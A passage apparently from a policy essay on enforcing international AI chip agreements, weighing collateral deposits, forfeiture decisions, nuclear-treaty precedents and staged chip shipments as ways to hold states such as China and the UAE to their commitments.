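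A second account from the same settlement is a closer match for chip deposits, because it had to last for years. Iran agreed to keep at least $500 million at a Dutch bank to pay American claims. The balance fell below that minimum in 1992, and Iran had been in breach for about eight years when an international tribunal ruled in 2000 that it had to replenish the account. States should therefore pay collateral in full at the start, or before each new group of chips enters service, rather than promise to add money later.

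The size of the deposit would be another problem. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so it could pay the $43.75 billion calculated earlier for a million chips, but it could also afford to lose that money.

Someone would also have to decide when a state had forfeited its deposit. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto action against themselves. A neutral panel could instruct the bank directly, but before any dispute began, both sides would have to agree on the panel's members and on the evidence it could accept.

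Existing nuclear agreements offer little to copy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't specify penalties. The IAEA can suspend its assistance to a state that breaks the rules and call for the return of equipment it supplied. Baker doubts these measures would deter a country from developing nuclear weapons. The equipment also isn't collateral, because the state already has it and can refuse to return it.

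Withholding future chips avoids this difficulty. A supplier could divide an annual order of 400,000 chips into four equal shipments and send each one only after inspectors had accounted for the previous one. A buyer caught after the first shipment would lose the other 300,000 chips, and no court would have to recover anything. After the final shipment, the threat would work only if the buyer wanted more chips the following year.

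This could work for a country that relies on American chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would be much weaker against China, which has kept domestic AI companies from buying some of the chips that the United States approved. The arrangement would also be one-sided unless China could withhold something in return, such as the rare earths whose export it restricted in 2025.
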